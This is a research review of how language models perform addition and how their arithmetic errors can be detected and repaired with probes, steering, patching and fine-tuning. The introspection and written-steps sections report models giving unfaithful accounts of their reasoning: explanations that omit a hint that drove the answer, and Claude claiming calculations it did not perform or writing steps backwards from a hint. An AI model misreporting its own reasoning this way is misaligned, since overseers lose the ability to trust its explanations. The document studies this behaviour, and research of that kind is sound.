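*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The dependence must run through the model's internal activity, so inferring the state from text the model has already written doesn't count. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it. The model's claim about carrying is inaccurate, so it fails the first condition.

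A model's description of the two parallel paths could be accurate and still fail the other conditions. If a later model's training data included the experiment on 36+59, the model might repeat the finding whether or not it adds that way. To rule this out, researchers could change how the model adds, for example by suppressing its lookup features, and check whether its explanation changes too.

Studies that intervene like this have asked models about things other than their method of adding, with mostly poor results:

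- Lindsey added activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the internal activity of Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time when he chose the best layer and strength.
- Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activity of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. In two of the models, a linear probe detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.
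- Eftekharizadeh put a sentence before multiple-choice questions claiming that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. In three models, this made them choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Yet in three of the four models tested, no more than 1.8% of the explanations mentioned the expert as the reason.

In Ferrara's experiment, the information was in the model but did not reach its answer. Training can fix this, since a model fine-tuned to report this kind of change did so almost perfectly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that models trained to explain the results of interpretability experiments make some use of privileged access to their own mechanisms. Explicit training on self-reports may not always be necessary, as *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a model whose faithfulness on a decision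 task rose to 0.83 without it.

Some accurate reports concern a model's general habits. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which models reported how heavily they weighed each feature of their options. The reports correlated with the weights behind the models' actual choices (0.54 and 0.50). But these weights are stable preferences, so a model could know them without knowing what happened in a particular forward pass, which it would need to know to explain how it got 95.

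### Writing the steps first

The same sentence about carrying can be true if the model writes it before the answer. Suppose a model adds 348 and 254 by writing "8+4=12, carry 1", then "4+5+1=10, carry 1", then "3+2+1=6", and finally "602". The stepwise algorithm is now in the text, and the pass that adds the hundreds can read the carry from there, so no pass has to follow a chain of carries internally. The model still adds 8 and 4 in a single pass, presumably with the same kind of lookup.

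In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), Dalton tested how much this helps. The test used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers published copies from successive stages of its later training. One copy had learned from example answers, the next also from preferences between answers, and the final one also from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each copy added two-, four- and six-digit numbers, in one test giving only the answer and in another working step by step.

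Writing steps raised the final copy's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. The two earlier copies' gains were not statistically significant, nor was the difference between the first and final copies' gains. These figures include only problems on which the model finished both answers. There were 383 such problems for the first copy but 291 for the final copy, which sometimes kept writing without reaching an answer. The figures therefore overstate how useful written steps are to someone who needs an answer every time.

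The improvement seems to come mostly from better steps. Dalton gave each copy the steps that another had written and asked for a final answer. All three were more accurate with the final copy's steps than with those of the earlier copies. The experiment does not show whether they calculated from these steps or took an answer directly from them.

To test whether the model uses a written carry, Dalton stopped it from attending to the phrase that applies the carry, such as "2+4+1 (carry)". The relevant digit changed only slightly more often than when he blocked a random phrase. When he also blocked the preceding phrase, where the model had worked out the carry, the digit changed in the final copy significantly more often than when he blocked two random phrases. The model can apparently recover the carry from nearby text when only one mention is blocked. But blocking both phrases also disrupted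 other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry can't explain the whole effect.

He had much less success with carries inside the model. Probes could read carries from the model's activity, but swapping activity between sums with and without a carry rarely changed the answer as a carry should. His best method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test cases for the final copy and 1.6% for the first. The internal carry may be spread out or stored in a form his methods can't isolate.

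The steps a model writes out may also not match how it got its answer. Anthropic found that when Claude wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, it did represent the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no sign of inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead there. Column addition is easier to check than a cosine because a reader can verify every line, but the model could still have ignored a correct line.

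For long sums, a model can also write code to do the addition. *AI-rithmetic* tested models on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits, with instructions to give only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version usually wrote a short Python script, and its remaining errors came from not using the script or from copying the result incorrectly.

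## How errors arise and how they can be detected

Wrong answers are useful evidence of how a model adds because different methods produce different errors. A model can answer 85 to 36+59 either because it dropped the carry or because it underestimated the size of the sum. Testing it on 32+53 helps distinguish these causes. That sum has no carry to drop, so only a model that underestimates the size is likely to answer 75.

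### Enough rules, too little support

Nikankin and colleagues considered two reasons why a bag of heuristics might fail in Llama3-8B. A prompt might match too few rules. Or it might match enough, but the neurons might not fire when they should, or might favour the right number too weakly when they do. To test these explanations, they compared 50 randomly chosen prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong.

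They found no support for the first explanation, since the prompts the model got wrong matched more rule neurons on average than those it got right. To test the second, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the logit its output vector gives the right answer, then summed the products for each prompt. The total was slightly higher on average for the prompts the model got right. They conclude that the model fails mainly because its rules promote the right answer too weakly.

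The difference is small, and the total measures only the support for the right answer. A model answers wrongly when another number has a higher logit, even if the right answer has strong support. For example, if the rules add 20 to the logit of the right answer and 19 to that of the strongest alternative, the model is right, but if they add 21 and 22, it is wrong. Comparing the total for the right answer with the total for the number the model gave would be more informative.

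Part of the difference between right and wrong answers may also reflect how division differs from the other operations, if the researchers sampled from all four together. Judging by the model's accuracy on each operation, division accounts for more than half of its wrong answers on these prompts but less than 40% of its right ones.

### Errors of exactly ten

All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 did worse when the numbers were larger. GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong. More than half of its wrong answers were numbers, and of those, 45.7% were exactly ten too low and 27.9% were exactly ten too high.

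Dropped carries do not explain the errors in which a two-digit sum is ten too low. The researchers first suspected them because a dropped carry lowers the sum by ten. If dropped carries were the cause, the units digits would add up to 10 or more in every such error. This is true of 45% of all pairs of digits, and the researchers found that it was not significantly more common in these errors than in other answers.

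Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at GPT-J's final logits for every possible answer from 0 to 198. The logits rise and fall, most often with a period of 10, so the wrong answers with the highest logits are those ten above and ten below the right one. The logits also tend to decline as the numbers get larger, which favors the lower of these two. This would explain why GPT-J's answers are more often too low than too high, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think it also explains why the model does worse on larger numbers.

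*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* argues that GPT-J forms the sum correctly and makes its mistakes when it turns the sum into logits. The carry test doesn't establish this, because the model could instead represent the sum inaccurately, with the right position on the circle for the last digit but a slightly wrong position on the circle with period 100 or on the line. That would produce errors of ten unrelated to carrying. In either case the error is in the size of the answer, as it was in GPT-2 XL when the long waves were removed.

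### Errors in the first digit, and in long sums

Models that write one digit at a time make different errors. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, ran the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 2B on 319,972 sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. The model got 3,329 (1.04%) wrong. The hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these, the tens digit in about 66% and the units digit in about 16%.

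The model writes the hundreds digit first, and it is the only digit that can depend on two carries. Errors in the hundreds digit may partly explain errors in the tens digit. If the correct sum is 401 and the model has written 3 as the first digit, it may well continue with a 9, because the closest it can still get is a number in the 390s.

On longer numbers, the mix of errors depends on the model. *AI-rithmetic* tested seven models on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made borderline carry errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the two numbers, for example by computing 5,555,550 + 123,456 instead of 555,555 + 123,456. The paper counted an error as a misalignment only if at least the first six digits of the answer matched a misaligned sum, which would happen by chance in about 0.002% of cases.

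The size of the shift seems to depend on the tokeniser. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which both appear to read digits in groups of three, most often shifted by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read single digits, most often shifted by one. GPT-5 also reads groups of three, and it was more accurate when the numbers' digit count was a multiple of three, leaving no shorter group at the end.

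Longer sums tend to contain more borderline carries. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 19 add up to 9 or 10, so a sum of two 20-digit numbers has about four such columns and a sum of two 100-digit numbers about 19. If a model made errors in 2% of these columns, it would get all of them right in about 92% of the shorter sums and 68% of the longer ones.

### How accurate models are now

Most of the models that researchers have studied internally are small and several years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Even the strongest models in *AI-rithmetic*, which appeared in February 2026, date from 2025. Most of them already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better. The prompt asked for only the answer, but several of the models are reasoning models that may work through a problem first, so these scores don't measure what a model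 can do in one forward pass.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reports that most of the tested models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning. Frontier models still cannot multiply two five-digit numbers this way. Llama3-8B, by comparison, got 84% of multiplications right when the answer had at most three digits.

Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products and a sum with several carries, so a model that can do it without writing out the steps should rarely fail on 36+59. Neither study tested models from late 2026 on short sums, however. Mistakes on such sums are probably so rare in these models that they would be hard to study or detect reliably.

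### Reading the right digit from a wrong run

When Gemma 2 2B is about to write a wrong digit, its internal activity may still contain the right one. Sun and colleagues tested this by training probes on the residual stream at the "=" token, separately for each of the model's 26 layers. The probes predicted only the hundreds digit, which is involved in nearly all of the model's errors, so the results don't show whether the tens and units digits are readable too.

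They selected 800 sums so that each hundreds digit from 2 to 9 came up equally often in the model's answers, and so that about half of the answers were wrong. They trained the probes on 70% of these and tested them on the rest. The probes were of four kinds:

- A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activity and rounds it to the nearest whole number.
- A logistic probe computes a separate weighted sum for each digit and picks the digit with the highest.
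- An MLP probe is a small network with one hidden layer of 512 units.
- A circular probe learns two directions, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and reads the digit from an angle.

If $x$ is the vector at the "=" token, the circular probe's estimate of the digit is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\text{atan2}(w_1 \cdot x,\ w_2 \cdot x)$$

where atan2 gives the angle of the point whose coordinates are the two weighted sums. An angle of 144°, for example, means 4.

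The linear probe failed in every layer. The other three improved with depth, and in the last four or five layers they identified the digit the model was about to write about 92% of the time. The circular probe did as well as the MLP probe with far fewer parameters, which fits Levy and Geva's finding that models store digits on circles.

The researchers then trained the same probes to read the true hundreds digit, and the probes' accuracy again exceeded 90% in the late layers. About half of the model's answers were wrong, so a probe that copied the model's choice would have been right only about half the time. The probes could therefore find the right digit in the model's activity in most of the runs where its answer was wrong.

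As with the carry probes, though, these probes might have done the sum themselves. As a control, Sun and colleagues trained MLP probes to read the digits of both numbers in layer 5, and these were 88% to 100% accurate, depending on the digit. If such a probe could add, it should also have found the hundreds digit of the sum in layer 5, but the probes could do this only in much later layers.

The control is reasonable but not decisive, because reading six digits one at a time is easier than adding them, and a probe trained on 560 sums may fail to learn addition even when all the digits are available. Later layers may also hold partial results that leave the probe less to compute. In the last layer of Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues could read a column's sum with 98.6% accuracy and the carry into it with 96.8%. A probe that found both would only need to add them. Sun and colleagues cautiously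 conclude that the residual stream contains partial and noisy information about the right result, which the probes refine and the model's output does not fully use.

### Predicting errors

If both the model's digit and the true digit are readable, a detector can compare them and flag an error when they differ. Sun and colleagues built three detectors from pairs of separately trained probes (circular, logistic and MLP). A fourth used two circular probes trained together, and a fifth was a single MLP that predicted directly whether the answer was wrong. On plain sums, most of them were right more than 90% of the time in the late layers, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and for a mixture of additions and subtractions.

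They also tested the detectors on written reasoning. They took addition-only word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, replaced the numbers with random ones from 100 to 999, and told the model to write each step as an equation in a fixed format. This produced 685 steps, about half of them wrong.

| Steps tested | Detector trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain three-digit sums | Plain sums | Over 90%, up to about 95% |
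| Written steps in a fixed format | The same kind of steps | 80% to 90% |
| Written steps in a fixed format | Plain sums only | About 85% |
| Steps in ordinary prose | Plain sums of numbers with three to five digits | At most 72% |

The transfer from plain sums to written steps is the most convincing of these results. The researchers collected the steps by taking the first equation from every solution without a wrong equation and the first wrong equation from every other solution. A right step was therefore always the first in its solution, while a wrong one could come later. A detector trained on these steps could use this difference to tell right from wrong, but one trained only on plain sums could not have learned it. The result also suggests that the model represents a sum similarly whether or not it is part of a longer text.

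### Detecting errors or detecting difficulty

The detectors might respond to hard sums instead of wrong answers. Sun and colleagues sampled their correct examples at random from all the sums the model got right, and most of those are easy. The wrong answers probably cluster at sums where a small change in the total changes the hundreds digit, as they do in other Gemma models.

Suppose every error occurs on a sum between ten below and nine above a multiple of 100, such as 394 or 401. About 20% of all sums fall in these ranges. A rule that flagged every such sum would catch every error and wrongly flag about 20% of the right answers. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it would be 90% accurate without using the model's answers.

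This example is invented and extreme, but results from Qwen3-4B suggest that something like it happens. On balanced data, simple classifiers on the last layer identified the digit the model was about to write with 98.8% accuracy and the true digit with 94.9%, but they detected whether the model's digit was right with only 82.4% accuracy. Wen and colleagues explain that the activity for wrong answers lies between the clusters for neighbouring digits, but so does the activity for some right answers, so the classifier mostly detects closeness to a boundary. They found no sharp division between right and wrong answers that could serve as an error flag. A fairer test of any detector would compare wrong answers with right answers to equally difficult sums.

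*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends error detection to whole solutions of maths problems. A linear probe on layer 27 of Qwen2.5-3B separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.955. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong solution than to a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing. Twenty training problems were enough to reach this level. In one wrong solution, the model used 30 as the number of days in a week and rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, while the probe gave the solution an error score of 0.932, compared with 0.004 for a right solution.

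The researchers describe this as the model knowing that it is wrong without saying so, but a probe cannot show that. The activity may reflect a problem's difficulty whether or not the model solves it. Using 30 for 7 is also not a failure to calculate, so this probe may detect something quite different from a missed carry. Probes trained on commonsense questions reached only 0.63 to 0.69, and those trained on maths transferred poorly to other subjects.

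The paper's subtitle calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal". Dalton found the same for carries. Pushing the activity of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct along the directions his carry probes had learned did not change the carries as intended. Such probes may still be useful for detecting errors, since detection only requires a signal that correlates with them.

### How many alarms are real

All of these accuracy figures come from test sets with about as many wrong answers as right ones. Wrong answers are much rarer in normal use, so most alarms can be false even if the detector is good.

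As an illustration, suppose a model gets 2% of its answers wrong and a detector classifies 90% of both the wrong and the right answers correctly. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are wrong, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 right ones. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 16%, are real errors. In general, if a share $r$ of the answers is wrong and the detector is right with probability $a$ on both kinds, the share of its alarms that are real is

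$$\frac{r\,a}{r\,a + (1-r)(1-a)}$$

The next table applies this formula to error rates from the studies above. The figures are still illustrative, because a detector may not be equally accurate on wrong and right answers.

| Situation | Share of answers that are wrong | Detector accuracy | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-J on two-digit sums | 19.5% | 90% | 69% |
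| Gemma 2 2B, written steps in the right format | 5.9% | 85% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 2B, plain three-digit sums | 1.04% | 95% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, plain three-digit sums | 1.04% | 90% | 9% |

As models make fewer errors, a larger share of the alarms from a detector of the same accuracy are false. If a newer model got one short sum in 1,000 wrong, fewer than 1% of the alarms from a detector with 90% accuracy would be real.

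A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Sun and colleagues ran their best detector on the 685 written steps and counted a step as wrong if any digit of its result was wrong. The detector flagged 200 steps, and 178 of them were wrong. If about half of all the steps were wrong, it missed nearly half of the errors and flagged only about 6% of the correct steps. In the model's normal output, where 5.9% of the steps are wrong, about a third of the steps flagged by a detector with these rates would be wrong.

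Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after a detector flags a step. When a sum is written as an equation, a calculator can easily check every step, so there is little need for a detector. Detectors could be more useful for reasoning in ordinary prose, where the sum is harder to extract, but that is also where they were least accurate. False alarms also matter less if the model keeps its correct answers on a second attempt, as it nearly always did when Sun and colleagues prompted it to redo the steps their detector had flagged.

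## Correcting errors from inside the model

Sun and colleagues used their detector for repair by making Gemma 2 2B redo the steps it flagged. After a flagged step they added a short message, such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:", and repeated the equation up to the equals sign, so that the model had to write the result again. They tried five messages on the 200 flagged steps, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right:

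| Message after the flagged step | Wrong steps corrected | Right steps kept |
|---|---|---|
| The step looks suspicious | 21 of 178 (11.8%) | 22 of 22 |
| The step looks incorrect | 21 (11.8%) | 22 |
| The calculation is incorrect | 18 (10.1%) | 22 |
| The step is definitely wrong | 16 (9.0%) | 21 |
| I made an error, let me add step by step | 11 (6.2%) | 22 |

Even the best messages corrected only about 6% of all the errors, because the detector missed nearly half of the wrong steps and most second attempts also failed. Those failures aren't surprising, since the same neurons receive the same two numbers and attention heads can copy the first wrong result, which is still in the text. The message that said the model would work step by step did worst, perhaps because the equation followed immediately and the model had to give the result right after the equals sign, with no room for steps.

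The method seems harmless, but 22 steps are too few to be sure. In every 1,000 steps of the model's normal output, the detector would flag about 31 wrong steps and 60 right ones, so most alarms would be false. Re-prompting would repair three or four of the wrong steps. If it also spoiled 6% of the flagged right steps, it would do as much harm as good. Even at that rate, there would be a one-in-four chance of seeing no damage in a sample of 22.

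### Overwriting the digit

Re-prompting uses the probe only to decide when to ask again. Wen and colleagues went further and let probes choose the new digit, in sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B. One probe reads the last digit of the column's own total from the final layer. Another estimates the carry potential, the continuous quantity from which the model seems to derive the carry. The correction then has three steps:

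1. Take all values within a tolerance $\delta$ of the estimated potential and round them down. The results are the plausible carries.
2. Accept the model's digit if it equals the last digit of the column total plus a plausible carry.
3. Otherwise, replace it with the last digit of the column total plus the carry that the estimate itself gives.

In 348+254, for example, the hundreds digits add up to 5 and the potential is 1.02. Suppose the model misses the carry and is about to write 5, and the probe estimates 1.03. With no tolerance, the only plausible carry is 1, so the method changes the 5 to a 6. With $\delta$ = 0.1, the values run from 0.93 to 1.13, so 0 and 1 are both plausible and the method leaves the wrong 5 in place. The tolerance keeps the method from changing correct digits near a threshold, but most of the model's errors are near thresholds too.

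Wen and colleagues compared this check with three simpler methods: re-prompting, steering (pushing the model's activity along a chosen direction), and replacing the model's digit with the output of a probe for the true digit.

| Method | Digits right | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.3% | – | – |
| Re-prompting | 79.9% | 0.08% | 99.98% |
| Steering | 88.3% | 30.6% | 97.0% |
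| Replacement by the probe's digit | 89.1% | 31.7% | 97.7% |
| Consistency check, no tolerance | 87.3% | 44.4% | 94.1% |
| Consistency check, $\delta$ = 0.1 | 89.6% | 30.5% | 98.1% |

The figures for re-prompting are inconsistent, because a method that changes almost nothing can't lower accuracy by six points. The difference may come from how the researchers scored the new answers. Either way, re-prompting corrected almost nothing on these long sums.

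The check without a tolerance corrects the most errors, but it spoils almost as many digits as it corrects. Of every 1,000 digits, about 137 start out wrong. The check corrects about 61 of these and spoils about 51 that were right. With the tolerance, it corrects about 42 and spoils about 16. It is only 0.4 points better than copying the probe's digit, so the theory about carries adds little accuracy. Wen and colleagues present the results mainly as a test of that theory.

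Their most useful experiment shows where the remaining errors come from. When the check without a tolerance used the true carry instead of the probe's estimate, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 96.0%. Using the true column total raised it only to 90.5%. Qwen3-4B adds up the column fairly reliably, but its activity doesn't contain a precise enough carry, or at least not one that this probe can read, so a correction that relies on that reading is also imprecise.

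### Copying activity from a run that succeeded

Naganna and colleagues report much higher repair rates. A model can get a calculation right in one form and wrong in another. Llama-3-8B got 75.4% of their multiplications right in symbols, 65.3% in word problems and 96.9% in Python code. The model may have a separate circuit for each form, or one circuit that sometimes receives or processes its input badly. Naganna and colleagues tested these two possibilities in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, using prompts whose answer is a single token.

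They first ranked the neurons in the later layers, separately for each form and operation, on 100 prompts that the model answers correctly. Patching every neuron on every prompt would take too long, so they began with an estimate called attribution patching:

$$E \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt, $a'$ is its activation on a prompt with a different answer, and $m$ measures how far the output moves towards that other answer. If the activation would change from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. A single calculation gives the slopes for all neurons, but the estimate is accurate only if the effect is roughly linear in the activation. Naganna and colleagues therefore used it only to pick 2,000 candidates per layer, then patched each candidate directly. They kept the neurons that ranked near the top in all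 three forms, which for addition in Llama-3-8B left 784 neurons.

The forms shared the largest proportion of neurons when the researchers compared the top 50 to 100 in each layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one form.

Two tests measured how much the shared neurons matter. In the knockout test, the researchers fixed only these neurons at their average activations, and faithfulness fell quickly. Fixing the same number of random neurons had little effect. In the keep-only test, they instead fixed all the other neurons in the later MLPs. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness nearly matched the full model's when they drew the shared set from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. The keep-only test left the attention heads and earlier layers untouched, so it shows that the shared neurons can stand in for the full later MLPs,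 but not that they can add on their own.

The repair experiment used calculations that the model got right in one form (the donor) and wrong in another (the target). The researchers ran both prompts and replaced the activations of the shared neurons at the target's last token with those from the donor. These are the shares of wrong answers that became right:

| Operation | Code to symbols | Word problem to symbols |
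|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | Over 97% | Over 97% |
| Multiplication | 80% to 85% | 80% to 85% |
| Division | Variable, falling as the set grows | About 90% |

Repairing errors in addition and subtraction required copying only the neurons shared among the top 50 in each layer. Copying the same number of random neurons repaired almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues suggest that the larger sets used for division include neurons with code-specific activity, which interferes with the answer.

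They conclude that the failures come from "activation states" of a shared circuit and not from separate circuits. But the copied activations may simply carry the answer from the successful run. Suppose the model answers 36+59 correctly in a word problem and wrongly in symbols. If the shared neurons write "95" in the first run, copying their activations into the second makes the model answer "95" there too, whatever caused the error. The repair then wouldn't show that the failed run was close to getting the sum right.

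Several findings support this suspicion. The neurons come from layer 16 onward in Llama-3-8B, and the answer becomes readable at layer 19 in the researchers' probes, so the copied activity includes the layers that write the answer. The labels of the shared neurons also fit, since about 79% of the addition labels for sums written in symbols describe the result rather than the numbers being added. The clearest evidence comes from the digit circuits that Baeumel and colleagues found in the same model. Copying the units neurons from one sum into another often changed the last digit of the second answer to match the first.

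Naganna and colleagues planned a control that takes the donor activity from a different calculation. If the neurons carry the answer, activity from 21+17 should make the model answer 36+59 with 38. If the activity only puts the circuit into a better working state, the model should answer 95. Their discussion of the results covers the matching and the random activity but gives no result for this control. A low repair rate would show only that the activity is specific to one calculation. To tell whether the neurons carry the answer, the researchers would also need to count how often the model gives the donor's answer.

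The experiment shows that the same neurons write answers in all three forms, since activity from a word problem works in a symbolic sum. It is weaker evidence about why the symbolic sum failed, because patching the last stage would hide an earlier fault, such as an error in how the numbers reached those neurons. The patch has no practical use as a repair, because it needs a correct run of the same calculation, which already gives the answer.

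### Pushing a single decision

A repair can work on new problems only if someone can choose the change in advance. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, tested such a change on a different kind of mathematical error. When calculating a determinant or an integral, a model sometimes writes a minus where a plus belongs and then does the rest correctly. They found that five open models all determine the sign mostly in the last quarter of the network. They then subtracted a single "minus" direction from the residual stream at the position where the model had written the wrong sign.

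In Llama-3.3-70B, this flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in integrals not used to find the direction. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, it flipped 24% to 70%, depending on the model and task. In Phi-4 it flipped almost none, although the researchers could locate the sign just as well there. About 15 layers of Phi-4 write the sign redundantly, and the written sign leads the other by a median of 17.8 logits, or odds of about 50 million to one. Agarwal and colleagues fixed their predictions before looking at the test data, and 23 of their 29 checks passed.

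A push strong enough to correct wrong minus signs also makes correct ones wrong, because it acts on the sign whether or not there is an error. In Llama-3.3-70B it left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged, but in the Mistral model it damaged correct answers of both kinds. The researchers also knew where each error was, because they replayed solutions they had already marked. In practice, the method would need a detector that could tell wrong minus signs from correct ones.

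The same difficulty would arise in addition. A direction that raises the carry might correct the answer to 348+254 when the model misses the carry, but it would cause an error in 348+251, which has no carry. In Phi-4, many neurons in several layers contribute to an answer like 95, so a change in one place may not outweigh the others.

### Changing the weights

Further training changes how the model handles every later prompt, so there is no need to find each error. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* showed that further training can make GPT-2 XL almost perfect at small sums. More recent work examines whether training a small part of the model is enough.

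*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) describes 32 copies of a model, each trained on two-digit arithmetic through a small add-on to a single attention layer (a method called LoRA). In the trained copies, the late MLP neurons that matter most for arithmetic became much more active, although the training did not change their weights. This suggests that the training strengthened mechanisms the model already had. It also fits the conclusion of Nikankin and colleagues that wrong answers come mainly from rules that promote the right answer too weakly.

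Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, tried to choose which part of the model to train by first finding where a solution goes wrong. They took a correct and an incorrect solution to the same word problem and fed the incorrect one back to the model one token at a time, letting the model finish the solution after each token. The decisive point is the first token after which the model reached a wrong answer. In one problem, the model had written that six girls were absent, followed by the word "but". Continuing with "no" led to a wrong answer, and continuing with "the" led to the right one.

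Next, they looked for attention heads and neurons that favour the right token at that point. They gave each component $i$ a value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 doubles the component's output and 0 leaves it alone, and adjusted these values to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left(\text{logit}_{\text{right}} - \text{logit}_{\text{wrong}}\right) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term rewards a lead for the right token, and the second penalises the number of components it takes. The search selected between 0.17% and 1.59% of the components, depending on the model. The researchers then trained only these for 50 steps. As a check, they also ran the same training on all components, and they trained each model with LoRA on a larger set of ordinary solutions. These are the shares of 2,000 test problems that each version solved:

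| Model | Before | Selected components trained | All components trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

Accuracy rose in every model, by almost the same amount whether the training changed all the components or only the selected ones. The gain seems to come from the examples, which focus the training on the decisive token, and not from the circuit. Side effects were small in both versions, with no score falling by more than 0.6 points on four tests of general knowledge and truthfulness, while LoRA's largest drop was 2.0 points. Training only a few components did help when the researchers used a cruder method to find the decisive token. In Gemma 2 9B, training everything then lowered the score on a trivia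 test by 4.0 points, while training the selected components lowered it by 0.4.

We can learn little about addition from these results, because Prakash and colleagues read the models' wrong solutions and found that most of the mistakes were in the logic, not the arithmetic. *RESCUE* (2026) trains only the circuits that its method links to a model's errors. It reports a rise from 80% to 91% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and from 75% to 78% on harder ones, but these scores also don't distinguish better arithmetic from better reading of the question.

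### Whether a finished model can be repaired

Nikankin and colleagues doubt that interventions on a trained model, such as steering, will improve its mathematics much. They write that improvement "may require fundamental changes to training and architectures", because a model that adds with a bag of heuristics combines many imperfect rules and has no single faulty part to fix.

Strengthening every rule equally may not correct an error, even when the error is attributed to weak rules. Suppose the rules together add 21 to the logit of 95, the correct answer, and 22 to the logit of 85. Doubling the output of every rule neuron gives 42 and 44, so the model still answers 85, with more confidence. An intervention has to strengthen the rules that favour 95 over 85, which requires knowing that 95 is correct.

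Sometimes the model contains the information needed to correct wrong digits, which is why the probes of Wen and colleagues could correct about 30% of them. Their experiment with the true carry suggests that for many of the other errors, this information is missing or too imprecise to use. The evidence on long sums mostly supports Nikankin and colleagues. That support is weaker for short sums in models like Llama3-8B, where the only high repair rates come from copying a correct run.

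The case for new architectures is weaker than the case for new training. The small transformers that Quirke and colleagues trained learned to carry correctly once their training included enough hard cases, and GPT-2 XL learned small sums without any change to its design. Part of the disagreement is about words, because further training can be described as either an intervention on a finished model or a change to training. None of these studies has shown a fixed change to a model's activity that makes it reliably better at sums it has not seen without damaging some that it already gets right.

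### Calculators, code and a better question

Correcting arithmetic with a calculator requires no knowledge of the circuit. On the equations that Sun and colleagues studied, a calculator would correct all 178 flagged errors and those the detector missed, with no false alarms.

A calculator wouldn't solve most of the problems, though. Gemma 2 2B wrote only 83% of its steps in the required format, and 94.1% of those were right, so wrong sums make up about 5% of all its steps and badly formatted ones 17%. A calculator also can't help when the model adds the wrong numbers, which is closer to the kind of error that Prakash and colleagues saw most often. Program-of-thoughts prompting, in which a model writes its solution as a program for a computer to run, has the same limit, because the program will add correctly but may be the wrong one for the problem.

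Writing a calculation as code can help a model even if nobody runs the code. When Naganna and colleagues asked models to complete a line of Python instead of the same calculation in symbols, accuracy on multiplication rose from 21.0% to 73.3% in Llama-3.2-1B and from 65.0% to 90.3% in Llama-3.2-3B. For Llama-3-8B, rewriting the question as code would remove most of the errors that the researchers repaired by copying neurons, and it takes one prompt instead of two runs and a list of neurons. Writing out the steps also helps, as Dalton found with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, but it takes more text and time.

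All of these remedies need a visible calculation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the year in a journal citation, or Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August, the text contains no sum to send to a calculator. The same is true when a model uses a total as an unwritten intermediate step. A model with access to a calculator would first have to detect that it is adding, and nothing in these cases prompts it to.

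Internal repairs are therefore most useful for hidden sums, and training is the most promising way to make them because it needs no error detector and adds no computation to each answer. Llama-3.1-8B uses nearly the same neurons for plain sums, months and hours, so improving those neurons might improve all three. Training might also harm the month and hour calculations, and a test on typed sums alone could miss that.
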